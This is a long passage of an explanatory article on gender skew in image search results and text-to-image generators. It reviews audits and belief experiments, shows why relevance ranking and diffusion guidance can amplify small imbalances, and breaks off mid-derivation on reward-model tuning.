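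| Search engine | "Person" | "Intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Ulloa and colleagues read Bing's ratio of 0.228 for "person" as four times as many men as women, but the underlying share is about two men for each woman. Google's 53% and Baidu's 46% are too close to half to count as evidence of a skew. The first row is the most useful for someone testing Google, because the results for "person" were balanced but adding one word to the query produced a majority of men. The Baidu figures deserve less weight, since they come from a few hundred images and from English queries on an engine that serves mainly Chinese users.

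Whether search results for politicians look biased can depend on what they are compared with. For *Finding the white male* (2024), Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova searched Google in 56 countries in August 2023, using the name of each chamber of parliament followed by the word "person". They conclude that Google underrepresents women. In a later paper they put women's share of the results at roughly 29%. That is far below half, but women held only 26.7% of the world's parliamentary seats in 2024. The results may therefore have roughly matched the membership of parliaments on average, though the audit didn't cover every country.

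Their audit of the 2023 Swiss federal election had a better reference, because an official list named every candidate. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, searched for all 5,883 candidates three weeks and one week before the vote. Women were 42.5% of the candidates, but 38.7% of the people in the images in the first round and 39.1% in the second. The researchers call this gap small. It differs from the skew for "bus driver" because a candidate's name normally settles the gender of the person being searched for, so much of the gap must come from other people in the pictures. Searches for female candidates returned about as many men as women, while searches for male candidates returned more men.

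For some queries, there is hardly any reference to compare the results with. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, searched Google for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations. They expected to see more women and children than men, because memorials and press photographs have long emphasised them. Women were about 40% of the adults shown and did not reach half in any location. The researchers did not check whether the people in the pictures were victims, and they note that some may have been perpetrators or politicians at commemorations. So the 40% describes what a searcher sees, but it can't be used to show that the results misrepresent the victims. Women's share was not linked to a country's gender equality score, so the pattern that Vlasceanu and Amodio found for "person" does not extend to every query.

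### How the pictures portray women

A page of results with the right number of women can still portray them differently from the men. In their second study, Kay and colleagues asked participants to describe the people in the images. Participants tended to rate people of a job's majority gender as more competent, professional and trustworthy, and were more likely to call pictures of the other gender provocative or inappropriate. Several of the top pictures of female construction workers showed models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. An audit that counts only perceived gender would treat these the same as pictures of women doing the job.

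Ulloa and colleagues measured the height of the face divided by the height of the visible body. Earlier experiments had linked a more prominent face with higher ratings for intelligence and ambition. On Google, the ratio was 0.06 lower for women than for men under "person" and 0.20 lower under "intelligent person", so the pictures of women showed relatively more of the body. Bing showed no clear difference for "person", and on Yandex men had the lower ratio. Of the 24 comparisons of how many women and men appeared and how they were framed, 13 were unfavorable to women, four were unfavorable to men and seven showed no significant difference.

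A count of women also misses differences in age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women looked younger than men in images from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Labellers' assumptions about age could have produced this result, so the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose birth dates are public. In these pictures, women were on average 5.35 years younger than men on Google and 6.5 years younger on IMDb.

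American census data show no consistent age difference between working women and men. The census does not publish age and gender together for each occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries. In every census year they examined, women in production and in services were older than men, while the Google images showed older men. The age gap was slightly more likely to favour older men in high-status jobs, but the correlation was only 0.08. The paper appeared in October 2025, but its main Google images come from the team's 2024 study, so it offers little evidence about Google's current results.

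### What the pages do to viewers

In Kay and colleagues' third study, people rated pages higher in quality when they matched the stereotype of a job. They were also more likely to choose stereotypical pictures for a business presentation. These preferences matter for any search engine that learns from clicks.

In the fourth study, researchers asked volunteers to estimate how many women and men work in various jobs. Two weeks later, they showed the volunteers pages of image search results whose gender balance they had altered, then asked again. The page had a weight of about 7% in the second answer, so the estimate usually changed by less than seven percentage points. For example, if someone first guessed that 30% of the workers were women and then saw a page with 80% women, the second answer would be 0.93 × 30 + 0.07 × 80 = 33.5%, assuming the rest of that answer simply repeated the first.

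Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger experiment, completed by 423 Americans. Participants in two of the groups each looked up 22 occupations in science, technology and the arts. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each job, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. The researchers compared how far each group's ratings were from zero in either direction.

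The uploaded pictures were much more gendered than the uploaded texts, by 0.42 on average. The effect on beliefs was smaller, with ratings in the image group 0.06 further from zero than in either of the other groups, which hardly differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. The team had found similar results in an earlier version of the experiment. However, participants chose their own pictures, so the experiment measures the combined effect of searching and choosing, and some of the skew may have come from the participants.

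Vlasceanu and Amodio found far larger effects, using jobs that most Americans have never heard of. They showed 130 people mock Google pages for chandler, draper, peruker (a maker of wigs) and lapidary. For each job, a participant saw a page with either 90% men or equal numbers of women and men. Before seeing the pages, most had guessed that a man was more likely to do the job. Afterwards, 58% of answers named a woman when the page was balanced and 31% when it was mostly men. Participants then saw pictures of a male and a female applicant and chose between them. They picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often after a balanced page than after a mostly male one. In two further experiments, pages with 70% women moved people's judgements towards women.

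The difference in size makes sense because people have seen many engineers and nurses, but a page of perukers may be all they know about that job. The small shift that Kay and colleagues measured is probably the better guide to familiar occupations. The larger shift is probably the better guide to jobs that are new to the searcher, as when a schoolchild looks up careers. Participants in the peruker study also answered the same question shortly before and after seeing the page, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

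Similar effects appear outside the labour market. In two experiments by Rohrbach and colleagues, pages that showed few women or few non-white politicians lowered people's estimates of these groups' share of a parliament by roughly 10 percentage points. Their analysis suggests that the lower estimates also made such politicians seem less electable. This second effect is less certain because the researchers could randomly assign which pages people saw, but not what they estimated.

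The same problem affects the most striking number in Guilbeault and colleagues' 2025 paper. Among participants who searched Google for pictures of a job, those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age of people in the job to be 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. But participants chose the pictures themselves, and people who think of a job as young may also think of it as female. In the control group, which saw no pictures of jobs, participants who expected a job to be mostly female also estimated a lower average age, by 2.15 years. A better estimate of what the pictures added is 0.84 years, which is how much wider the gap was in the group that saw pictures, after allowing for the particular job and participant.

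Four separate teams have measured a short-term effect on beliefs, using different tasks and pictures, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts. The longest follow-up was three days, in Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study. It used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. After three days, only the image group still showed a stronger association than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability. Immediately after the task, the image group's scores did not differ significantly from the text group's.

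Langston suggests that many small exposures could add up over the years, as do Vlasceanu and Amodio, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. There is also little evidence about real decisions. In the Swiss election, Rohrbach and colleagues found that the share of women in a candidate's image results did not predict the candidate's votes. This doesn't rule out an effect, since they had no record of which candidates each voter had searched for.

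### How old the evidence is

The large counts of occupational search results in the table above come from 2013 to 2020, and Ulloa and colleagues' figures for Bing and Yandex come from 2021. Since then the companies have changed their ranking methods, websites have added new pictures and searchers have clicked on different ones. Results can shift within months: when Vlasceanu and Amodio compared the 30 countries they had searched in both August and November 2021, the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.60. The 10% figure for chief executives is therefore weak evidence about Google today, although it is good evidence about Google in the summer of 2018.

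Newer occupational audits tend to examine image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), for example, covers 20 occupations in four versions of Stable Diffusion, where women's average share of the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce. These gaps are several times as large as the average gaps in the older search audits, but they come from a different kind of system and a different list of jobs, so they can't replace a new count of search results.

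Audits are also limited by their choice of queries. *Perceptions in Pixels*, a 2024 study of real users' queries, points out that earlier researchers mostly picked their own, such as "doctor" and "engineer". Hand-picked job titles are useful for comparing search results with labour statistics, but they don't show how often ordinary users see skewed results. According to Balestri, the study found that general searches about people returned mostly young, light-skinned people, with the second-lightest of the ten Monk skin tones the most common.

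## Why ranking by relevance can fill a page with one group

The usual justification for sorting results by score is the probability ranking principle, under which a search system should show items in order of how likely they are to be relevant to the user. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a textbook chapter by van Rijsbergen, gives the full version, which is that if the system estimates each probability as accurately as its data allow, no other order based on those data will serve the user better. CLIP's similarity score is not a probability, but sorting depends only on which score is higher. Sorting by score therefore follows the principle if items with higher scores are more likely to be relevant.

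The proof is short. If p₁ is the chance that the first item on the page is relevant, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on, the expected number of relevant items on a page of K is

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

Swapping an item on the page for one with a lower chance reduces this sum, so the K items with the highest chances make the best page.

This argument rests on the chapter's stated assumption that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others in the collection. The chapter also quotes an objection by the information scientist Goffman that a document someone has already found may raise or lower the value of the rest. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle can be justified under certain assumptions but is not valid where they fail. He considered judging each document separately to be the main problem.

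### How a smaller interest drops off the list

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) worked out a consequence of this for film recommendations at Netflix. Suppose a user has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, and the system has to pick the ten films the user is most likely to watch next. If it knows nothing about individual films beyond their genre, it should recommend ten romance films, because romance is always the better guess and is right 70% of the time. Matching the user's tastes by guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time would lower the accuracy to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

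A real system also takes into account that some films are more popular than others, so the best action film could make the list. From a large set of film ratings, Steck estimated that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. But this user chooses romance 70 / 30 = 2.33 times as often as action. The tenth romance film is therefore 2.33 / 2.1 = 1.11 times as likely to be watched as the best action film, and the list contains no action films. For a user with a 60/40 split, the ratio would be 1.5 / 2.1 = 0.71, and the best action film would make the list. How much a smaller interest loses depends on how uneven the user's interests are and on how quickly the likelihood of being watched falls from the top film in a genre to the ones below it.

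Steck points out that this can happen even when the data are free of bias. A system that drew films at random according to their probabilities would keep the 70/30 balance on average, but unlikely films would sometimes land near the top and make the list less accurate. He proposes re-ranking the list. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) traced this idea through 53 papers in a survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations*.

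Steck's list serves one person with a known history, whereas an image search page for "engineer" serves many people about whom the engine may have little information. The same arithmetic applies if those people, as a group, want different kinds of picture.

### Ten pictures for "engineer"

Suppose 60% of people who search for "engineer" want a picture of a man and 40% want a picture of a woman. A picture of the kind they want has a 0.3 chance of satisfying them, and a picture of the other kind has none. A picture of a man then has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 chance of satisfying a random searcher, and a picture of a woman has a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 chance. The probability ranking principle sorts pictures by this chance, so it puts every picture of a man above every picture of a woman.

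A page of ten men has an expected 10 × 0.18 = 1.80 satisfying pictures. A page of six men and four women has 6 × 0.18 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.56. If the system's objective (the quantity it maximises) is this sum, it shows the all-male page.

Now suppose the objective is that the searcher finds at least one satisfying picture. With m men and w women on the page, the chance of this is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7ᵐ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7ʷ)

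because each picture of the wanted kind fails with probability 0.7.

| Men and women on the page | Expected satisfying pictures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.80 | 58.3% |
| 9 and 1 | 1.74 | 69.6% |
| 8 and 2 | 1.68 | 76.9% |
| 6 and 4 | 1.56 | 83.3% |
| 5 and 5 | 1.50 | 83.2% |

The all-male page can't satisfy more than 60% of searchers, however good its pictures are. Replacing one picture of a man with one of a woman lowers the expected number of satisfying pictures by 0.06 but raises the success rate by 11 percentage points. Neither objective includes a term for fairness or diversity. The mixed page has a higher success rate because a searcher who needs one picture gains nothing from finding another.

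Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, turned this second objective into a ranking method for text search. It chooses each result as if the user had found nothing relevant above it. In the engineer example, it starts with a picture of a man. If that isn't what the searcher wanted, the chance that they wanted a man drops from 60% to 51%, so the second picture also shows a man. If that one is wrong too, the chance drops to 42%, and the third picture shows a woman. Continuing this way gives six men and four women.

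Chen and Karger tested their method on 249 topics from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. It found at least one relevant document in the top ten for 83.5% of topics, compared with 79.1% for ordinary ranking, but the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 33.3% to 26.9%. The two objectives therefore conflict on real data as well as in invented examples. Two people had separately judged the documents for 50 of the topics. The share of these topics with a result relevant to the first person rose from 66% to 80%, and for the second it rose from 62% to 82%. Chen and Karger wrote that ordinary ranking "puts all its eggs in one basket". When they searched Google for "virus", none of the top ten results was about medical viruses.

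### How many pictures does a searcher need?

A consumption constraint is a limit on how many results a person can use. A diner can eat at one restaurant tonight, and someone making a slide may need one picture of an engineer. *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all items of the wanted type are equally likely to please, maximising the expected number of liked items fills the whole list with the most popular type. Under the same assumption, it proves that maximising the chance of at least one liked item makes the types approach equal shares as the list gets longer, even if one type is much more popular than another.

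The engineer example shows why the equal split happens. Each extra picture of a man adds 0.7 times as much to the success rate as the one before. A lead of one or two pictures is enough to offset the difference between 60% and 40%, and after that pictures of men and women alternate. The best page of 100 pictures would have 51 men and 49 women.

The result weakens when people need many pictures from a short page. Peng and colleagues simulated a ten-item list for users whose tastes split 70/30, where each item had a 50% chance of pleasing a user with the matching taste. A user who could use one or two items was best served by six of the popular type and four of the other, while one who could use five was best served by ten of the popular type. On a list of 100, even a user who could use ten did best with a nearly even split. The case for a mixed first page therefore depends partly on how many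 pictures people take from it, and is stronger for a pupil who needs one picture for a poster than for a designer filling a brochure.

The two objectives also react in opposite ways to poor pictures. Suppose pictures of women satisfy the people who want them with probability 0.15 instead of 0.3, perhaps because many show models in costume, as Kay and colleagues found for construction workers. Women then fall further behind under the sum objective, but under the at-least-one objective the best page of ten has five women instead of four. On a very long page, women would take about 69% of the places, because it takes more of these pictures to give the searcher a good chance of finding a satisfying one. Peng and colleagues compare this to a supermarket, which sells more milk than ice cream but gives ice cream more space because people are choosier about it.

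### Do searchers have a gender in mind?

Treating gender as part of what the searcher wants is a simplification. Many people who type "engineer" probably want a clear picture of someone at work and don't care about the person's gender. If each picture has a 0.3 chance of satisfying them, a page of ten will contain three satisfying pictures on average and has a 97% chance of containing at least one, whatever the mix of genders. A mixed page and an all-male page then score the same on both objectives.

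Search logs show that people sometimes want results for a particular gender. Raj, Craswell and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, studied 4.7 million cases from Bing's 2021 logs in which someone repeated a query with a word such as "women" or "male" added. These additions were 15.7 times as common as average for shopping and fashion, where gender often decides which product fits, but only 0.3 times as common for science and 0.2 times for technology. When people clicked a result after adding the word, 62% of the time it had not appeared on the original query's results page.

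Raj and colleagues found that under-representation in the results could not by itself explain why people add gender words to their searches. Neither could the theory that people mention a gender only when it differs from what others would assume. Some people added "men's" to basketball searches that already returned mostly men's scores, perhaps to filter out the rest.

*Show me a "Male Nurse"!* (Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to the theory of unexpected genders. In its pilot study, 224 Americans read short texts about women or men and wrote queries to find them. The queries named the gender for 81% of the texts that went against a stereotype and 62% of those that fitted one. If equal numbers of people wanted pictures of male and female engineers and behaved like this, 38% of those who wanted a man and 19% of those who wanted a woman would leave the gender out. Two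 thirds of the queries without a gender would then come from people who wanted a man, so an engine could estimate correctly that most people who type just "engineer" prefer pictures of men.

The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary searches, because the participants had just read a text about women or men, and people rarely do that before searching. If only 6% and 8% of people named the gender, the neutral queries would split almost evenly.

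### How a small advantage grows at the top

A page can fill with men even when searchers have no preference, because an engine shows only a tiny part of its pool. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 suitable pictures of engineers, half of women and half of men. The relevance scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but the average for men is half a standard deviation higher. This gap is modest, since a randomly chosen picture of a woman would still outscore one of a man 36% of the time.

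The table shows the expected share of men among the highest-scoring pictures and the signed skew Δ_K that Wang and colleagues use. A skew of 0 means equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means only men.

| Pictures shown | Part of the pool | Men | Δ_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | top 50% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | top 10% | 71% | 0.42 |
| 100 | top 1% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 10 | top 0.1% | 85% | 0.70 |

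The share of men rises with the score because a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step away from its middle. Near the middle, the two curves are almost the same height. Far to the right, where the best scores are, the women's curve gets close to zero before the men's, which is shifted right by half a standard deviation. If men make up 85% of the top results, about one in five pages of ten images would show only men.

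Collecting more pictures can therefore make the page more skewed, even if the pool stays evenly split between men and women. If the engine has 1,000 suitable pictures, a page of ten shows the top 1% and is about 80% male. If it collects 9,000 more in the same equal proportions, the page shows the top 0.1% and is about 85% male.

A skewed pool adds to the effect. If 70% of the pictures show men and the gap in scores stays at half a standard deviation, the top 1% will be about 90% male. The exact figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which real scores may not. If very high scores were more common than that, the share of men would rise more slowly towards the top.

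### Where the advantage comes from

CLIP is trained to match each image with its own text. If most of the training pictures with "engineer" in their text show men, signs of a male appearance help the model find the right match, and the objective does not discourage using them. When someone searches for "engineer", the same signs can raise the score of a man's picture. This is consistent with the finding by Kong and colleagues that pictures of men were concentrated among CLIP's higher scores for that query.

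*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a legal study for the Council of Europe, describes the same problem in hiring. In one example, a company trains a system to find good employees and defines them as people who are rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job better. The company chose punctuality as the target, just as the developers of a search engine choose captions or clicks.

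Clicks can give pictures of men an advantage even if the images start out equal. In the engineer example, 100 views of a man's picture would satisfy 18 searchers, and 100 views of a woman's picture would satisfy 12. If satisfied searchers click, an engine that ranks by click rate will learn these rates correctly and show ten men. The pictures of women then get no more views, so the engine collects no new evidence about them. A searcher who wanted a picture of a woman may try again with "female engineer", but that click will count towards the longer query, so the record for "engineer" will contain mostly the choices of people who were content with pictures of men.

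How much of this happens in commercial engines is only partly known. Microsoft and Google both say they use data on how people interact with results. In *Graph-RISE*, Google researchers Juan, Lu and colleagues (2019) also trained an image model on such data. They labelled each of about 260 million pictures from Google Image Search with the queries for which users had selected it, about 40 million different queries in all. They also trained the model to place two pictures closer together if people often selected both in the same search. If users mostly select pictures of men for "engineer", this method attaches that label mostly to pictures of men.

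That last step is an inference. Juan and colleagues trained embeddings and tested them on tasks such as recognising objects, which does not show how Google's live search engine ranks pictures of people. Kay and colleagues' raters preferred stereotypical pages, which makes biased clicking plausible, but rating a page in an experiment is different from using a search engine. Reese (2024), in *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes*, reports that Guilbeault describes a feedback loop in which clicks on male bankers bring up more male bankers. Guilbeault's team counted pictures and tested people's beliefs, but did not measure the loop. There is good evidence that search engines use clicks and some evidence that people favour stereotypes, but there is no public measurement of how much the use of clicks turns that preference into a skewed page.

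### Is the skew a bug or the objective?

Google has offered another explanation. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that in 2016 its image search returned mugshots for "three black teenagers" and mostly happy children for "three white kids". Google told HuffPost UK (*Three Black Teenagers*) that its image results were "a reflection of content from across the web", including how often types of images appear and how people describe them. On this view, the fault lies in the available images and their captions, and the search engine reproduces it.

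This is partly true, because pools differ a great deal. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* compared search results from several sites in the summer of 2019. Women made up 74% of the librarians in results from Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, but only 27% in those from Wikipedia. For computer programmers, the figures were 34% and 10%. Ranking may have affected these figures too, since they cover search results and not whole collections. Still, an engine that drew its images of programmers from Wikipedia would have had trouble showing many women, whatever its objective.

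An engine that reflected the web would show the same mix of men and women as the suitable pictures on the web. Taking the top 0.1% doesn't do that if one group's scores are even slightly higher. Guilbeault told Reese that there are ample pictures of both women and men for every occupation his team studied, so a shortage can't explain the skew. Google could therefore fill a page with female engineers if it chose to. But the pool could still be unbalanced, since a million pictures with 20% women would include ample pictures of women, while a random page of ten would show only about two. In the same interview, Guilbeault called Google "just a routing system" that reflects other parts of the internet, so he doesn't blame ranking alone.

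Google has also changed its ranking when the results were bad enough. In December 2016, neo-Nazi sites were among the top web results for questions about the Holocaust, according to a report in the business magazine *Fortune* (Roberts, 2016). Google was at first reluctant to intervene, citing the integrity of its algorithms, but announced changes about a week later. The case concerned web pages, not pictures of people, but it shows that Google can treat a ranking as its own decision, whatever the web contains.

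The objective doesn't seem to explain everything, either. If real engines worked like the simple engineer model, every job with a majority of men would have an all-male page. Kay and colleagues and Pew found much more mixed pages in their audits.

The simple model fails because it assumes an endless supply of equally good pictures. Peng and colleagues also worked out what happens when the items of each type get steadily worse. With a 60/40 split of tastes and a long page, the result of the sum objective depends on how fast quality falls. If the hundredth-best picture in each group is a tenth as likely to satisfy as the best one, about 69% of the page will be men. If it is only a hundredth as likely, the share falls to 60%, which matches the searchers' tastes. The same objective can therefore produce a page of only men, a mild exaggeration or a proportional page. The slight exaggeration that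 Kay and colleagues found is compatible with ranking by relevance, but it doesn't prove that ranking caused it.

Isolated bugs are a poor explanation for the pattern across audits. A faulty filter or a batch of mislabelled photographs might distort the results for one query, but it would not make women's average share too low in four separate audits of many jobs. A pool that is short of women everywhere could do that, and so could an objective that slightly favours men for most jobs. The calculations above show only that a system with accurate estimates, a balanced pool and no programming errors can still fill a page with one group, so someone who looks only for defects could find nothing to repair.

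### How to find the cause

An engineer with access to the pool and the scores can tell the possible causes apart by comparing three sets of pictures for the same query.

The first set is a random sample from the relevant pool. The engineer collects candidates without using the model's score, for example by searching captions for the job title, and asks people to mark the pictures that show someone doing the job. A few hundred marked pictures give a fair estimate of women's share. Raters may be stricter with pictures that go against a stereotype, so it is worth checking whether they reject pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and looking at the rejected ones.

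The second set is the page that users see, the top K by score. It helps to calculate Δ_K for several values of K. If a small gap in scores causes the skew, the skew should shrink as K grows, as it does in the table for the pool of 10,000. If Δ_K is about the same for 10, 100 and 1,000 pictures and close to the value for the random draw, the ranking adds little to the skew.

The third set uses the same scores with a different selection rule. One option is to find the score above which raters accept, say, 95% of the pictures, and draw K pictures at random from those above it. All of these pictures are good matches by the engine's own standard, so the random draw removes only the effect of small differences in score. Repeating the draw many times gives a stable average.

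Here are three patterns that an engineer might see, with the share of men in each set.

| Random draw from the pool | Top K by score | Random draw above the cut-off | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The pool has few women |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | The rule turns small differences in score into places on the page |
| 50% | 90% | 85% | The scores favour men so strongly that few women pass the cut-off |

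Real results will often have more than one cause. Suppose the shares were 70% in the pool, 90% on the page and 75% in the third set. The pool would account for 20 of the 40 percentage points between the page and an equal split, and the ranking for the other 20. The third set's share is 15 points lower than the page's, so most of the ranking's contribution would come from the order of pictures that are all good matches. Ten pictures from one query are too few to be sure of any of this, so the engineer should average over several wordings or many jobs.

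Outsiders can't draw from a commercial engine's pool, but they can try a weaker version of the third test by shuffling the results they collect. The University of Washington describes such an experiment on results from Google, Baidu, Yandex and the Korean engine Naver. For strongly skewed queries, such as "CEO" with "United States" added, shuffling alone made the top results more balanced. Shuffling can only do this if the lower results are less skewed than the top ones, so the order must have contributed to the skew. For "truck driver", where the skew was smaller, shuffling did not help, and the researchers had to use employment statistics to bring the top results closer to the real workforce.

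## How image generators fill in what the prompt leaves out

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in a series of steps.

To train such a model, developers take a picture x₀ with its caption and add a random amount of noise:

x_t = x₀ + σ_t ε

Here ε is the noise and σ_t sets its strength. The model predicts ε from the noisy picture and the caption, and training reduces the error in that prediction. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little and repeats. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the comparison of four Stable Diffusion versions, used 30 of these steps for each picture. A different starting noise leads to a different picture.

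A picture that is almost all noise could have started as a photograph of a man or of a woman. The prediction with the smallest expected error is an average of both possibilities, weighted by how often each occurs with that caption. If every prediction were perfect and the steps were small enough, the finished pictures would match the proportions in the training data. For example, if 70% of the training pictures with a caption showed men, 70% of the pictures generated from that caption would too. A page of ranked search results can show only men even when the underlying pictures have the same 70% proportion.

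In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on a toy problem with known proportions. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the digit standing for an occupation and the colour for gender. The share of red ran from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. A diffusion model trained on these pictures reproduced the shares to within about two percentage points.

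The relevant proportions are those among images with the same caption, which may differ from those for the job overall. Suppose a training set has 70 pictures of male engineers and 30 of female engineers, and the captions mention gender for 10% of the men and 40% of the women. That leaves 63 men and 18 women captioned only "engineer", so a model that matched this data perfectly would draw men 78% of the time for that word. If it draws men 95% of the time, something else must have added to the skew. Likely sources are guidance, tuning with a reward model, and text that the system adds to the prompt.

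### Guidance

Pictures from a plain diffusion model often match the prompt only loosely. Most systems therefore use guidance, a setting that pushes each picture towards a stronger match. In the common version, the model makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt y and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

ε_guided = ε(∅) + w (ε(y) − ε(∅))

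When the guidance scale w is 1, the system uses the model's prediction for the prompt unchanged. Typical defaults are much higher, such as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and 4 for FLUX.2, a newer generator from Black Forest Labs. Many systems let users change the scale.

In theory, guidance multiplies the probability of each unprompted picture by p(prompt | picture)^w, which measures how well the picture fits the prompt. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula for groups, if all pictures in a group fit the prompt equally well:

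share of group g ∝ p(g | prompt)^w × p(g)^(1−w)

The first factor contains the group's share when the model uses the prompt without extra guidance, and the second contains its share when the model has no prompt.

If unprompted pictures are half women and half men, the second factor is the same for both groups and cancels out. For a prompt where the unguided model draws 70% men, setting w to 3 then makes the ratio of men to women 0.7³ to 0.3³, or 0.343 to 0.027, which is about 93% men and 7% women.

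Now suppose 60% of unprompted pictures show women. Dividing by the squares of the unprompted shares gives 0.343 / 0.4² = 2.14 for men and 0.027 / 0.6² = 0.075 for women, or about 97% men. A generator that draws more women without a prompt draws fewer female engineers, because the prompt "engineer" now changes the share of men more and guidance exaggerates that change.

The table applies the same formula to other prompts, with w = 3.

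| Men without guidance | Men with guidance, if unprompted pictures are 50% women | Men with guidance, if unprompted pictures are 60% women |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 40% | 23% | 40% |
| 30% | 7% | 15% |

In the last column, a job with equal numbers of women and men becomes mostly male. The share of women rises only for jobs in which the unguided model draws more than 60% women.

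Real generators follow this formula only roughly. At w = 7 and with an even unprompted split, the formula would raise a 70% share of men to 99.7%, a larger change than Kim and colleagues usually measured. Two reasons are that the guided steps don't sample exactly from the theoretical distribution and that pictures within a group differ in how well they fit the prompt. For example, if every picture of a woman has a fit of 0.5, while half the pictures of men have 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the averages are equal and the generator draws equal numbers of women and men at w = 1. At w = 3, the average of the cubed values is 0.125 for women and 0.26 for men, so men make up 68% of the output. Kim and colleagues prove that the theoretical shares stay the same at every scale if the whole distribution of fit, not only its average, is the same for each group.

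A generator's total bias can be split into two parts. Model bias is the gap between the target and the group's share at a reference guidance scale, which is w = 1 for an ordinary model. Guidance bias is any further change when the user moves to another scale. If the target is 50% women and the generator draws 30% at w = 1 and 20% at w = 7, model bias accounts for 20 of the 30 missing percentage points and guidance bias for the other 10.

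To measure guidance bias, the researchers asked three generators for face photos of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance scales. They made 100 pictures per occupation and scale, and repeated this with three sets of starting noise. On FLUX.2, women's share of the pictures for an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between scales. At the worst scale for each occupation, the gender split averaged about 94 to 6.

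Guidance also had different effects on mostly male and mostly female jobs. For 25 of the occupations, Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales using four wordings of the prompt. On FLUX.2, a higher scale increased the majority gender's share for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male jobs, but for only 39.6% of those about mostly female jobs. On SD3, the figures were closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

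According to the formula, guidance should leave a group's share unchanged when it equals the group's unprompted share. The measured balance point was 61% women for SD3 and 63% for FLUX.2, so Kim and colleagues conclude that both models lean towards women when they have no prompt. When they made the empty prompt more male, the balance points fell to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female jobs shrank. This is good evidence that the lean helps cause the difference, because changing it had the predicted effect. The cause of the lean is unknown, since the developers haven't published their training data. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may come from an attempt to rebalance the training, which would then have backfired at the guidance scales people use.

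Their remedy, StayFair, uses the same adjustment. For each prompt, it searches for a version of the empty prompt that keeps women's share nearly constant across scales. On FLUX.2, this reduced the average variation from 15.9 to 8.4 points with little change in picture quality. The search requires many test pictures for each new prompt, but a version that uses only ten achieved about two thirds of the improvement on SD3. StayFair leaves the model's bias in place, so an occupation that starts at 20% women will stay near 20%.

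Model bias can be large. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which ran every version at a guidance scale of 7.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed women in 22% of its pictures of social workers, while 82% of American social workers are women. According to the formula, guidance could lower the share of women from 82% to 22% only if more than 82% of unprompted pictures showed women. It is much more likely that the model drew too few female social workers before guidance had any effect. Across the ten mostly female jobs in the study, 57.6% of the pictures showed men.

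The same study found no steady improvement from one version to the next. Men's share of all pictures was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in SD3 Medium. But a guidance scale of 7.5 may affect each version differently, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from the models and how much from guidance.

### Reward models

After the main training, developers often improve a generator with a reward model, which scores pictures as people would. They can use the scores to tune the generator, to adjust the starting noise, or to choose the best of several pictures. Choosing the best is ranking on a small scale, and it can favour a group in the same way.

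When developers tune a generator, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise it may learn to produce a few high-scoring pictures and little else. Suppose the original generator draws a share p₀ of men, pictures of men score r_m and pictures of women score r_w. With a penalty of strength b, tuning looks for the new share p that maximises

p r_m + (1 − p) r_w − b [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

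The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new shares are from the old ones. At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp((r_m − r_w) / b)

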